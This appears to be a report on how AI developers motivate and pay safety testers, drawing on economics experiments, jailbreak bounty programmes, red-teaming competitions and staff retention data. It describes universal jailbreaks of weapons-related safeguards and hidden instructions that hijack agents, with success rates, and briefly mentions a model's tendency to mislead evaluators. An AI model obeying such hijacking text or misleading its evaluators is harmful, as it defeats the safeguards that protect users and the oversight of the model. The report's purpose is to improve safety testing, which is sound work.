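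Under the ordinary system, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the licence of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, and many wanted a cheap report showing that they met the standards. They paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while honest measurement at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

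Duflo and colleagues randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with these rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

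Near the end of the second year, the researchers also repeated readings at some plants under the ordinary system to measure how often auditors there filed false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the repeat readings showed that 59% did. For 73% of plants, auditors reported readings in a narrow band just below the limit, which made the plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard.

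The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, but auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit. Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. The regulator already reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so those plants risked the most severe punishment if auditors reported honestly.

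Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a plant met the standard when working under the new system. The change in reporting therefore did not come only from more honest firms taking over the work. Firms reported more honestly because the researchers had changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work, without any appeal to the importance of clean air.

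Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each rule contributed, because they applied all the rules to every plant in the new system and had too few plants to test them separately. Some rules might also do little alone. Without repeat measurements, a plant could pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would help auditors attract clients even with checks. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to cover the measurements.

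Auditors reported more honestly from the start of the first year, before their fee depended on accuracy. The researchers estimate that the fee rose by 21,000 rupees on average while proper measurement added about 26,000 rupees to costs, so the higher fee was not much of a reward for honesty. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations. This suggests accuracy pay also helped, but something else may have changed at the same time.

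A bonus for accuracy discourages auditors from exaggerating or understating a plant's pollution, because either error would disagree with the repeat measurement. A bonus for each violation would have encouraged exaggeration.

### Repeat checks for AI evaluators

The Gujarat reform offers an alternative to relying on a tester's mission or paying for each finding. A developer could have a second team retest a random sample of models without telling the first team which ones. Suppose that half of all models have a fault, and that, as in the earlier example, a careful team finds an existing fault 80% of the time and a careless team 20%. A careful second team would catch a fault that the first team had missed in 32% of models if the first team was careless (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8), but in only 8% if it was careful (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). If an employer initially saw a 50% chance that the first team was careless,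 one such catch would raise it to 80%, whereas a report of no fault from the first team raised it only to 60%.

This assumes that the two teams miss faults independently. Teams that share tools and ideas about where to look will often miss the same fault, and the check will then make both look better than they are. A developer would learn more from a second team with different methods, though the teams would also disagree more often for honest reasons.

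Repeat checks are also better at exposing false reports than at making evaluators more skilled. Gujarat's auditors could have measured pollution properly with standard equipment, but often had no reason to. A tester who cannot think of the right attack will not find it just because someone else may repeat the test. Duflo and colleagues' results are therefore most relevant where an evaluator might be tempted to soften a report, and less relevant to METR's difficulty finding people with the right skills.

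AI companies have so far adopted little of the Gujarat system. OpenAI chose its four embedded evaluators and negotiated their terms, and Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, as the plants paid their auditors before the reform. To copy the reform, developers would have to pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the evaluators. Random assignment would be hard while only a few organisations can do the work, because a developer might get an evaluator who lacks the expertise its model requires. A fund that paid evaluators a fixed fee could still remove some of the pressure to please the client.

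### Working for the other side

In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) tested the effect of working for a mission one opposes. Before the 2012 US presidential election, they recruited 207 students whose political views they had surveyed weeks earlier. They randomly assigned each student to prepare letters to independent voters in Ohio for either Barack Obama's campaign or Mitt Romney's. Everyone had 15 minutes and received $20, and some also earned 50 cents or $1 per completed letter.

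Without a payment per letter, students working for their preferred candidate completed an average of 14.7 letters, and those working for the opponent completed 6.3. The payment raised these averages to 16.6 and 11.8, increases of 13% and 86%. This fits the theoretical prediction that such payments increase effort more among people who do not care about the mission. However, students who received the payment to work for the opponent still completed fewer letters than those who worked for their preferred candidate without it.

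Much of the difference came from students who refused to work. Between 25% and 45% of those assigned to the other side produced no letters, compared with one student assigned to their own side. Strong feelings also mattered more among students assigned to the other side. Students who had earlier given money to their own candidate in a survey exercise produced 31% fewer letters for the other side than students who had given nothing, but about the same number for their own side.

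An AI company is unlikely to have many testers who dislike it as much as these students disliked the opposing candidate, because such people rarely apply. But a tester may come to oppose the company after joining if it changes its plans. Carpenter and Gong's results suggest that a bonus would recover much of that tester's output on simple, countable tasks, but they do not establish how it would affect a search that requires imagination. Such a tester might even search harder for faults, because fault reports do not always help a developer that wants to release its model, whereas every letter in the experiment helped the candidate.

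Experiments with other workers also suggest that sharing a mission raises effort. In *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, Gerhards (2013) ran an online experiment with employees of a humanitarian non-profit. At every piece rate, they chose to work harder for a project whose mission matched their own. *What drives motivated agents* reports an experiment on why this happens, and finds that people care mostly about whether the employer shares their mission. So doing useful safety work may not be enough to motivate a tester who thinks the company's leaders see it as public relations.

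### Recognition and room to fail

Praise sometimes works better than money. In *No Margin, No Mission?*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack (2014) studied hairdressers and barbers in Lusaka, Zambia, whom a public health organisation had recruited to sell female condoms to their customers. Some sold as volunteers, while others kept 10% or 90% of the price. Another group earned no money but received a star for each sale, displayed on a chart in the salon. The group that received stars sold about twice as many packs as the others, and those who kept a share of the price sold no more than the volunteers.

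Sales were low in every group, so even 90% of the price earned the hairdressers little. The stars also showed customers that the hairdresser was helping to prevent HIV. An AI company can praise a red-teamer in front of colleagues, but it often has to keep a serious jailbreak secret until it has a defence. A star for each fault would encourage red-teamers to hunt for easy faults, just as a bonus would. A developer could avoid this by recognising people for well-designed tests, including those that found nothing, though someone would have to judge the design.

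The timing of rewards matters in work that requires exploration. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from a previous manager described a reasonably profitable strategy in the business district, but players who experimented could find a better one near a school. Some received a fixed wage, some a share of the profits from every round, and some a share of the profits from only the last ten rounds. By the end, about 80% of those paid only for the last ten rounds were selling near the school, compared with about 60% of those on the fixed wage and 40% of those paid for every round.

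A red-teamer faces a similar choice between familiar jailbreaks, which steadily produce minor findings, and an untried approach that may fail for months. A quarterly target for findings would favour the familiar jailbreaks. A fixed salary allows exploration, and a reward for the best discovery at the end of a long period might encourage it more. But Ederer and Manso could measure profit exactly in every round. A developer that paid only for later discoveries would have to decide what each one was worth, and a red-teamer who explored well might find nothing because the model was sound.

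In List and Momeni's experiment, more workers cheated or shirked after a social-responsibility message about the employer's charitable giving, which had nothing to do with the task. List and Momeni suggest this was moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done good allow themselves to behave worse afterwards. The mission sessions in Pakistan were about the purpose of the visits themselves, which may be why they improved the work. If so, a developer would improve testing more by explaining who relies on a test than by praising its employees' donations, although no experiment has compared the two messages.

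### Does money destroy motivation?

Psychologists have warned since 1971 that payment can reduce people's enjoyment of a task. The best-known evidence from economics concerns very small payments. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) gave 160 Israeli students 50 questions from an intelligence test. Students who were paid nothing for correct answers got about 28 right on average. Those paid a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents) per correct answer got 23, and those paid one or three shekels got about 34. In a second experiment, schoolchildren collected less for charity when they could keep 1% of the donations than when they received nothing. Those who could keep 10% collected more than those who could keep 1%, but no more than the unpaid children.

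Later experiments did not find the same drop. Pokorny (2008), in *Pay—But Do Not Pay Too Much*, found that a small piece rate raised performance and that a larger one lowered it again. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *What Motivates Effort?*, asked online workers to press two keys alternately for ten minutes. Workers averaged 1,521 points with no piece rate, 1,883 when paid one cent per 1,000 points, and 2,175 when paid ten cents per 100 points. Pressing keys is dull and helps nobody, so there was little enjoyment or pride for payment to reduce. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether tiny payments always reduce effort, but a weaker test of how they affect volunteers who care about a cause.

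Crowding out could take several forms, and the evidence differs for each. In the strongest form, people do less when an employer pays them. These experiments offer little support for that, apart from the smallest payments in Gneezy and Rustichini's experiments. The bonus increased visits in Pakistan, and Carpenter and Gong's students wrote slightly more letters for their own candidate when they were paid per letter. However, Gerhards found signs of crowding out at high piece rates, so the effect of pay may depend on the amount, even among committed people.

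Khan's study did not support the weaker version of this claim, that people do less after the payments stop. In the month after the scheme ended, workers who had received only the bonus still visited slightly more households than the control group, though this difference could have been due to chance. Theory predicted that withdrawing a bonus would do the most harm to people new to a task, and these workers had been in the job for years.

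After the scheme ended, workers who had received both the bonus and the mission sessions visited 3 percentage points fewer households than those who had attended only the sessions, or 6.5 points fewer after Khan adjusted for differences between the workers. Perhaps the bonus had led them to think of extra visits as something to do for money. But a year later, Khan's team asked the workers whether they would draw up a list of households with pregnant women or young children for no pay. About 75% of those who had received both agreed, compared with 72% of those who had attended only the sessions, 61% of the control group and 56% of those who had received only the bonus. The combined group's willingness to work unpaid suggests that the bonus had not destroyed their motivation.

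Comparisons across studies don't show a general loss of motivation either. In Cerasoli and colleagues' data, groups that received incentives reported almost the same intrinsic motivation as groups that did not. Gerhart and Ledford (2013), in *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, call the alleged damage "more smoke than fire". But Irsova's meta-analysis of experiments on financial incentives finds that, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish striking results, payments improve performance only slightly, even in the laboratory.

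The claim that money destroys motivation is therefore too strong. It also has little to do with the high salaries that AI developers pay, because almost all of these experiments concern payments for doing a particular task, and a tester's salary does not change with each transcript they read. Cerasoli and colleagues distinguish between direct incentives, such as a sales commission, and indirect ones, such as a base salary. Intrinsic motivation predicted performance more closely in samples with indirect incentives (a correlation of 0.45) than in samples with direct ones (0.30). Only eight samples had indirect incentives, so the difference is uncertain, but it gives no reason to think that a good salary stops people from working out of interest in the job.

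### What an employer has to be able to check

The experiments all measured something that researchers could count or verify. Some kinds of AI testing produce similar outputs.

| Experiment | Output | How researchers verified it | Similar work in AI testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan | Visits and health checks | They asked households | Completing a planned set of tests |
| Duflo and colleagues | Pollution readings | Engineers measured again | Reporting scores that another team can reproduce |
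| Carpenter and Gong | Letters | They counted them | Labelling a batch of transcripts |
| Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack | Packs sold | They counted sales | Reporting jailbreaks that colleagues can repeat |
| Ederer and Manso | Profits | A computer recorded them | Finding a new kind of fault |
| Gneezy and Rustichini | Correct answers and donations | They marked the tests and counted the money | Catching planted faults |

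None of them measured how carefully someone had searched when there was nothing to find.

Unlike a mission, a bonus requires the employer to verify the work. Khan could pay for visits only because surveyors went to the households every month, and the accuracy bonus in Gujarat required engineers to repeat the auditors' readings. Without those checks, workers could have claimed visits they never made and auditors could have kept inventing numbers. An employer that can't check a tester's search for flaws can't expect similar results from a bonus for it.

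The mission sessions in Pakistan improved work that managers did not check. Researchers had to ask households to detect the improvement. The workers were not paid for the extra pregnancy checks, and those who attended the sessions did not think anyone was watching them more closely. This is the best experimental evidence here that a mission can improve the parts of a tester's job that an employer can't see. However, it comes from a single district where workers could meet the mothers and children they were helping, while a tester who spends a week reading transcripts may never learn whether the work protected anyone.

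## Bounties, competitions and paid crowdworkers in red-teaming

Developers don't advertise performance pay for salaried testers, but they often pay outside red-teamers by result. In a bounty or competition, the company pays only for faults that red-teamers can demonstrate, so it doesn't have to judge how carefully they searched. Evidence from software security suggests that larger rewards can bring in many more reports of the most serious faults, but that a general increase in rewards produces few extra reports for the money.

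### From paid attempts to paid results

Anthropic paid some of its early crowdworkers per task, through Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli et al., 2022) found that some of these workers reused one template with small changes, which let them finish tasks faster without thinking much about whether the attacks were useful. In a labelled sample of about 3% of the data, the most common subjects included discrimination, hate speech and violence. Terrorism was among the less common, and pay per task gave workers no reason to spend longer on a rare but graver harm.

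Companies that offer bounties pay for results rather than attempts. The rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) are typical for dangerous subjects. Accepted applicants sign a non-disclosure agreement and join through HackerOne, which runs bounty programmes for other companies. Anthropic gives them free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the current safeguards, along with a list of harmful questions about biology. To earn a bounty, they must find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to a wide range of questions. Anthropic's staff grade the answers for detail and accuracy, and the company pays up to $35,000 on a sliding scale.

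Anthropic decides at its "sole" discretion what counts and keeps the grading scheme internal, so bounty hunters can't work out beforehand what a partial success will earn. Secrecy makes sense when the answers could help someone build a weapon, but it also means hunters have to trust Anthropic to decide fairly how much it owes them.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have paid for

Anthropic has used bounties mainly to test its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that block answers about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, an average of about 16 hours each. They had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak, and nobody did. A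 single $15,000 reward would have come to less than $5 for each hour the group spent.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a demonstration version to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the challenge drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, and that four teams won a total of $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another did so with a borderline-universal one, and the other two used several separate jailbreaks. These results show that it would have been risky to treat the first group's failure as proof that the approach was unbreakable. The first group didn't necessarily search badly, though, because the prototype and the demonstration differed.

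Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced the next round, which offered up to $25,000 and closed on 18 May. Anthropic made it invitation-only so that staff could respond to submissions quickly. Four days after the round closed, Anthropic moved the participants to its new model, Claude Opus 4. The maximum reward has risen from $15,000 to $25,000 and then $35,000. One likely reason is that jailbreaks have become harder to find, so the same reward would pay less per hour. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

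OpenAI at first excluded safety faults from its bounty programme because it considered them "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. It later made an exception for biological and chemical risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty* offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did it with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the questions to five and again offered $25,000 only for the first success. In July OpenAI (2026) made the biological bounty an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

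OpenAI also launched a public bounty for other safety faults. In *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program*, OpenAI (2026) asks for evidence that an attacker can hijack one of its agents, that an agent can do something harmful, or that users can evade bans and other restrictions. The program excludes ordinary jailbreaks. The top payment is $7,500, according to the reporter Tom Quinn.

People can earn far more for finding conventional security flaws. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that OpenAI raised those rewards in November. The midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI now pays more for well-written reports, gives regular contributors larger bonuses through a five-tier loyalty scheme, and sets aside bonus money for people who test newly launched features.

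Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs competitions with prizes from several developers. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), the company's biggest competition so far offered $300,000 and ran until 2 November. The sponsors were Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI.

| Programme in 2026 | Fault it pays for | Maximum reward | Open to | Source |
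|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreak on biological threats | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, biological | Universal jailbreak on biological threats | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked or harmful agents, evasion of bans | $7,500 | Public | Quinn |
| OpenAI, security | Flaws in software | $172,000 with bonuses | Independent researchers | Pogorelec |
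| Gray Swan competition | Hidden instructions that hijack an agent | Share of $300,000 | Public | Kahn |

OpenAI's top reward for software flaws is about 23 times its top reward for hijacked agents, so a bounty hunter who could find both and cared only about money would probably look for software flaws first. Criminals will also pay for some software flaws, so a company may have to offer more to get honest reports. The gap therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI thinks software flaws are 23 times as harmful.

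### Competitions

Competitions pay many people small amounts and a few people larger ones. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which ran for about a month in spring 2025, had $171,800 in prizes. Half of the money, $86,000, went to the people who broke the most models on the most tasks. Another $45,000 was to be split among all successful attacks. If 3,000 attacks shared $15,000, for example, each would be worth $5. The organisers reserved $25,800 for the first person to break a given model on every task released in a round, $5,000 for newcomers, and $10,000 for people who caught models refusing harmless requests.

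*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a red-teaming competition in which almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The prize money came to about $2.80 per success, or $86 per participant. An automated panel judged each attack immediately, and participants could appeal to experts at the British and American government AI institutes. A second success on the same task and model earned no additional points.

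*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later three-week competition with a $40,000 prize pool. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Prize money again averaged $86 per participant.

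Participants' skill varied widely around these averages. Dziemian and colleagues warn that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the most widely effective family, which together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. A developer might learn more by attracting this person than by attracting 400 additional participants of average skill.

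Gray Swan now finds it harder to attract capable red-teamers. Matt Fredrikson, its chief executive, told Kahn that in the first competition, in 2024, clever participants could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day. Modern agents are more robust, and attacking them takes more technical knowledge, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. About 15,000 people belong to the company's online community, but Fredrikson said the number would be falling if the company had not worked hard to keep members interested.

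### How much a higher reward buys

*Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) estimates how strongly hackers respond to software bounties, using HackerOne data from August 2014 to January 2020 that covers more than 50,000 valid reports. For the median programme, which received four valid reports a month, it estimates an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning that a 10% larger bounty would bring in about 1% to 2% more valid reports. The median bounty was about $367.

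At a constant elasticity of *e*, doubling the bounty multiplies the number of reports by 2 to the power of *e*. For a programme with the median number of reports and the median bounty, this gives:

| | Before | Doubled, elasticity 0.1 | Doubled, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | $367 | $733 | $733 |
| Valid reports a month | 4.00 | 4.29 | 4.59 |
| Total bounties a month | $1,467 | $3,144 | $3,370 |
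| Cost of each additional report | – | about $5,800 | about $3,200 |

On these figures, doubling the bounty would bring only three to seven more reports a year. These additional reports would be expensive because the company would also pay double for the four it would have received anyway.

Sridhar and Ng conclude that reputation, experience and altruism motivate hunters more than money does. The elasticity alone doesn't establish this, because a hunter who badly wants a bigger bounty may work much harder and still find little if few faults remain. Sridhar and Ng also had no data on how serious each fault was, and they think they probably underestimated how much hunters respond to money. HackerOne, where Ng worked, had a commercial interest in showing that companies with small budgets can run successful bounties. But its programme managers thought the best hunters respond more to money than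 beginners do.

Google's experience supports the managers. In July 2024 it roughly tripled its top rewards for flaws in its most sensitive systems, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left rewards for its least sensitive systems unchanged. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. The total number of flaws found rose from about 37 to 50 a month, an elasticity of 0.206, close to Sridhar and Ng's upper estimate. But the number found in the most sensitive systems rose tenfold, from one every three months to more than three a month, while the average payment for them slightly more than doubled. Reports that Google's reviewers considered exceptional rose from 1.5 to 5.7 a month.

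After Google raised its bounties, each additional report of a flaw in the most sensitive systems cost it about $17,600. This was only slightly more than the new average payment of $16,600, because Google had been receiving so few of these reports that it spent little extra on ones it would have received anyway. A company that wants more reports of serious flaws should therefore raise the rewards for those flaws rather than all rewards.

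The increase hardly changed the number of newcomers, but it attracted a small group who were unusually productive, which is a selection effect. Hunters already in the programme didn't find more flaws overall, but they found more of the valuable ones. They seem to have redirected their time, which is an effort effect. This fits the multitask model from economic theory, except that Google could recognise the most valuable work and so could pay for it.

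The tenfold rise is based on only six flaws before the increase and 20 after it, so its exact size is very uncertain. Google didn't assign the higher rewards at random, and it launched a separate bounty for its cloud services three months later. Other large companies kept their rewards the same, so Google may have drawn hunters away from them. If Anthropic and OpenAI both raised their rewards, they might partly be bidding for the same few people.

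OpenAI's increase in its reward for biological jailbreaks, from $25,000 to $50,000, resembles Google's increase because it also applied to one serious type of fault. But it could uncover far fewer faults, because Google has a huge amount of software to search, while a well-defended model may have only a few universal jailbreaks or none.

Surveys also suggest that money matters. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, rewards were among the most important motivations for the bug hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed in 2023. This is compatible with a low elasticity if hunters use rewards to choose between programmes but can't easily find more faults.

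Hunters may also leave a programme for a newer one, where nobody has yet reported the easy faults. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) found that older programmes received fewer reports when new ones opened. Sridhar and Ng object that companies may have opened programmes because existing ones were doing well, which would distort the comparison. In their own data, they found no clear effect of new programmes, but older programmes (at the 75th percentile of age) received about 2.6 fewer reports a month than younger ones (at the 25th). AI developers may have less of a problem with ageing programmes, because they replace their models every few months and so give hunters something new to attack. But a new model can also make a hunter's unfinished work worthless. For example, OpenAI stopped accepting biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 on 27 July and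 told hunters to attack GPT-5.6 instead.

### Work that bounties don't pay for

A company can pay by result only if it can define a result, so this kind of payment favours faults that are easy to prove. OpenAI requires attacks that hijack an agent through hidden text to work at least 50% of the time. An attack that works 20% of the time would not qualify, although a criminal who got 1,000 agents to read it could expect to hijack 200 of them. For faults outside its listed categories, OpenAI wants a direct path to harm and a specific remedy. A jailbreak may meet that standard, but a vague tendency to mislead evaluators probably will not, even though it could be the more important discovery.

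Hunters also risk earning nothing for valid findings, because companies usually pay only the first person to report a fault. The median HackerOne programme took 52 days to resolve a fault, which left plenty of time for other hunters to find it again without being paid. Suppose ten equally skilled people compete for a single $25,000 prize, and each has a 20% chance of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89%, so each competitor can expect about $2,200 on average. With 50 competitors, the figure falls to $500. Anthropic's lowest salary for a red-team engineer works out at about $1,200 a working day, so an engineer who could get that job would have little financial reason to spend more than about two days on the ten-person contest, or half a day on the larger one.

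Paying only the first finder also rewards speed and secrecy. Two hunters who each have half an idea might do better together, but each risks losing the prize by talking. The organisers of Gray Swan's 2025 competition told participants to keep their attacks private until 30 days after it ended. This protects the models and makes the ranking fair, but participants can't learn from each other until then.

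Poor reports cost money too. Sridhar and Ng note that public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports. Most reports to Google don't reveal a fault. Suppose a public programme receives 100 invalid reports a month and an engineer on $320,000 a year spends an hour on each. The wasted time would cost about $15,000 a month, or ten times what a programme with the median number of reports and the median bounty pays its hunters. People can now also use AI to write plausible reports about faults that don't exist. OpenAI's higher payments for good reports may help, since a working demonstration is harder to fake than a description. Private programmes avoid much of the problem by choosing who takes part, but they may exclude talented people they don't know.

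The greatest weakness of bounties for safety testing is that someone who searches carefully and finds nothing earns nothing. Anthropic benefited from the 3,000 hours that people spent on its prototype, because their failure was evidence that the filters worked. Yet a participant who tried every reasonable approach had no more claim to the prize for a universal jailbreak than one who gave up after ten minutes. Google partly solves this problem by paying some established hunters a retainer for regular participation, with bonuses for what they find. A leading hunter on HackerOne told Sridhar and Ng that this arrangement was attractive. With a retainer, a company again has to check hunters' effort, but it can watch how they work over several months and decline to renew the agreement if they seem careless.

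### When machines can do the searching

Automated red-teaming is best at the kind of work that bounties pay for. A program can try thousands of attacks if another program can detect which ones succeeded. Sridhar and Ng point out that scanning software could already find some flaws at almost no extra cost, so a company that pays a bounty for such flaws is paying someone else to run a tool it could run itself.

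AI has moved more faults into this category. According to Gray Swan's *Latest News*, its 2025 study with Stanford found that specialised AI agents could outperform most human professionals at breaking into real computer systems, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI's engineers use its models to find and reproduce flaws and to test the repairs, in a programme called Defense Factory. Yet OpenAI raised its bounties fourfold during this work, which it would have had little reason to do if machines could already fully replace outside hunters. It also plans a security "sprint" that combines AI with outside researchers (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*).

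Automation changes which human work is worth paying for. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, one person wrote 63 similar attacks. At $5 per success they would have earned $315, mostly for variations that a machine can now produce. The developer needed the original idea, so it would do better to pay a large amount for the first example of a new kind of attack and little or nothing for variations. Anthropic already does something like this by paying only for jailbreaks that are both novel and universal.

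People are also useful because they differ from the developer's tools and from each other. According to Sridhar and Ng's summary, Maillart and colleagues found that the number of faults in a programme grew more than proportionally with the number of hunters. A company that runs 1,000 copies of the same attacking model gets much less variety than it would from 1,000 people. Somebody also still has to decide whether an unexpected action was harmful, which is hard to score automatically. These are reasons to pay for human judgement, though not necessarily by result.

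### Finding future employees

Competitions let employers see people's work before their CVs. The best performer in Gray Swan's original series was a lawyer from Melbourne, who might never have passed an employer's first check for technical experience. Gray Swan promised the top ten people in its 2025 challenge a faster route to interviews at the company and at the UK AI Security Institute. The company now awards training certificates and invites strong performers to do paid testing for clients. It also promotes the weekly contests in its *Proving Ground* as a way to build a record that gets people hired. METR used to tell applicants that it might consider them for a full-time job if they did especially well on one of its bounties.

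A competition with many tasks is a better test of skill than a single large bounty. In the 2025 challenge, participants could attack up to 44 scenarios on up to 22 models, so one lucky success made little difference to the final ranking. When 183 people fail to find a universal jailbreak, an employer can't tell from the results who came closest. Task difficulty also matters. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that in a ten-day contest HackerOne helped to run in September 2025, about 98% of the 217 active players solved the first task and only 34% solved the last. Because nearly everyone solved the first task, an employer would learn almost nothing about a candidate from it, and would learn much more from the last.

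Confidential bounties help the company that runs them more than they help participants' careers. Although Anthropic values disclosed bounty reports when it hires red-teamers, participants in its own model safety bounty may not reveal a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. They may say publicly only that they took part. Anthropic therefore knows who its best participants are, while METR or OpenAI would have to rely on the participant's word. This confidentiality gives Anthropic an advantage in recruiting them and may discourage people who join a bounty mainly to build a reputation.

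An employer can learn little from a good ranking about why someone took part. Most people in Gray Swan's competitions could expect to earn very little, so many probably enjoyed the challenge, wanted experience or hoped to be among the few big winners. Someone can have any of these motives without caring whether AI is safe. Competitors also receive instant feedback and know that there is usually a flaw to find, while a salaried tester may work for weeks without feedback or any assurance that a flaw exists. An employer could test how the best competitors work under those conditions by giving them a paid trial on a model with no known faults and reading their notes to see what they tried and when they stopped.

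## Retention figures and job moves

Anthropic's employees have been less likely to leave than OpenAI's, and engineers move from OpenAI to Anthropic far more often than the other way. People often credit Anthropic's mission, though the rapid rise in the value of its shares also gave employees good reason to stay, even if they didn't care about safety. None of the figures below separates safety staff from other employees.

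### Who is still there after two years

The best-known retention figures come from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), which used public LinkedIn profiles. Among people each company had hired at least two years earlier, it calculated the share who were still there after two years. The last column of the table converts this share into an average yearly loss.

| Employer | Still there after two years | Average loss per year |
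|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 10.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 11.7% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18.1% |
| Meta | 64% | 20.0% |

After two years, a team of ten new testers would have eight left at Anthropic's retention rate and six or seven at OpenAI's.

The definition matters because people often quote the figures loosely. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes the 80% as the retention rate for employees hired over the last two years, which would include people who had started a month earlier. But according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, Anthropic hired SignalFire's group earlier, between 2021 and early 2023, before the industry's largest pay rises.

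Very few of Anthropic's current employees belong to that group. The company grew from 940 people at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in September 2026 (Weinberg, *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*). At least 82% of the September staff had therefore joined in the previous 21 months. SignalFire (2026) published no new two-year figures for these companies.

Anthropic's two-point lead over DeepMind could easily be due to chance. SignalFire doesn't publish how many people each percentage is based on, but if Anthropic's group had 150 people, chance could move the result by about six points in either direction. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance.

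LinkedIn profiles have other weaknesses. People write their own and may be slow to record that they have left a job. The profiles also don't reliably show whether someone resigned or lost their job, which matters for Meta's figure because the company laid off thousands of employees in 2022 and 2023. That figure covers all of Meta, because LinkedIn doesn't list its AI division separately.

A company-wide figure can also hide large differences between jobs. At 12 large technology companies, SignalFire found attrition of about 9% among engineers and 13% among sales and design staff. Safety staff could differ from their colleagues by much more without outsiders noticing. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 100 of them in safety. If only half of the safety staff and 750 of the other 900 employees stay for two years, the company can still report 80% retention.

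### Moves between rivals

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor.

Ratios like these depend partly on the size of the companies, and SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted for that. If one company has 2,000 engineers, another has 500, and 2% of each group moves to the other in a year, 40 people will go to the smaller company and 10 to the larger one. That is a ratio of 4 to 1, although neither group is keener to move. SignalFire expected some imbalance because Anthropic was a fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

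Later figures compare how many people a company hires with how many leave. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War* gives SignalFire's August 2025 figures for engineers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures for researchers and advanced engineers, which the data company Zeki produced a year later. Zeki used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies and left out managers, interns and non-technical staff.

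| Company | Engineers hired per departure (SignalFire, year to August 2025) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per departure (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
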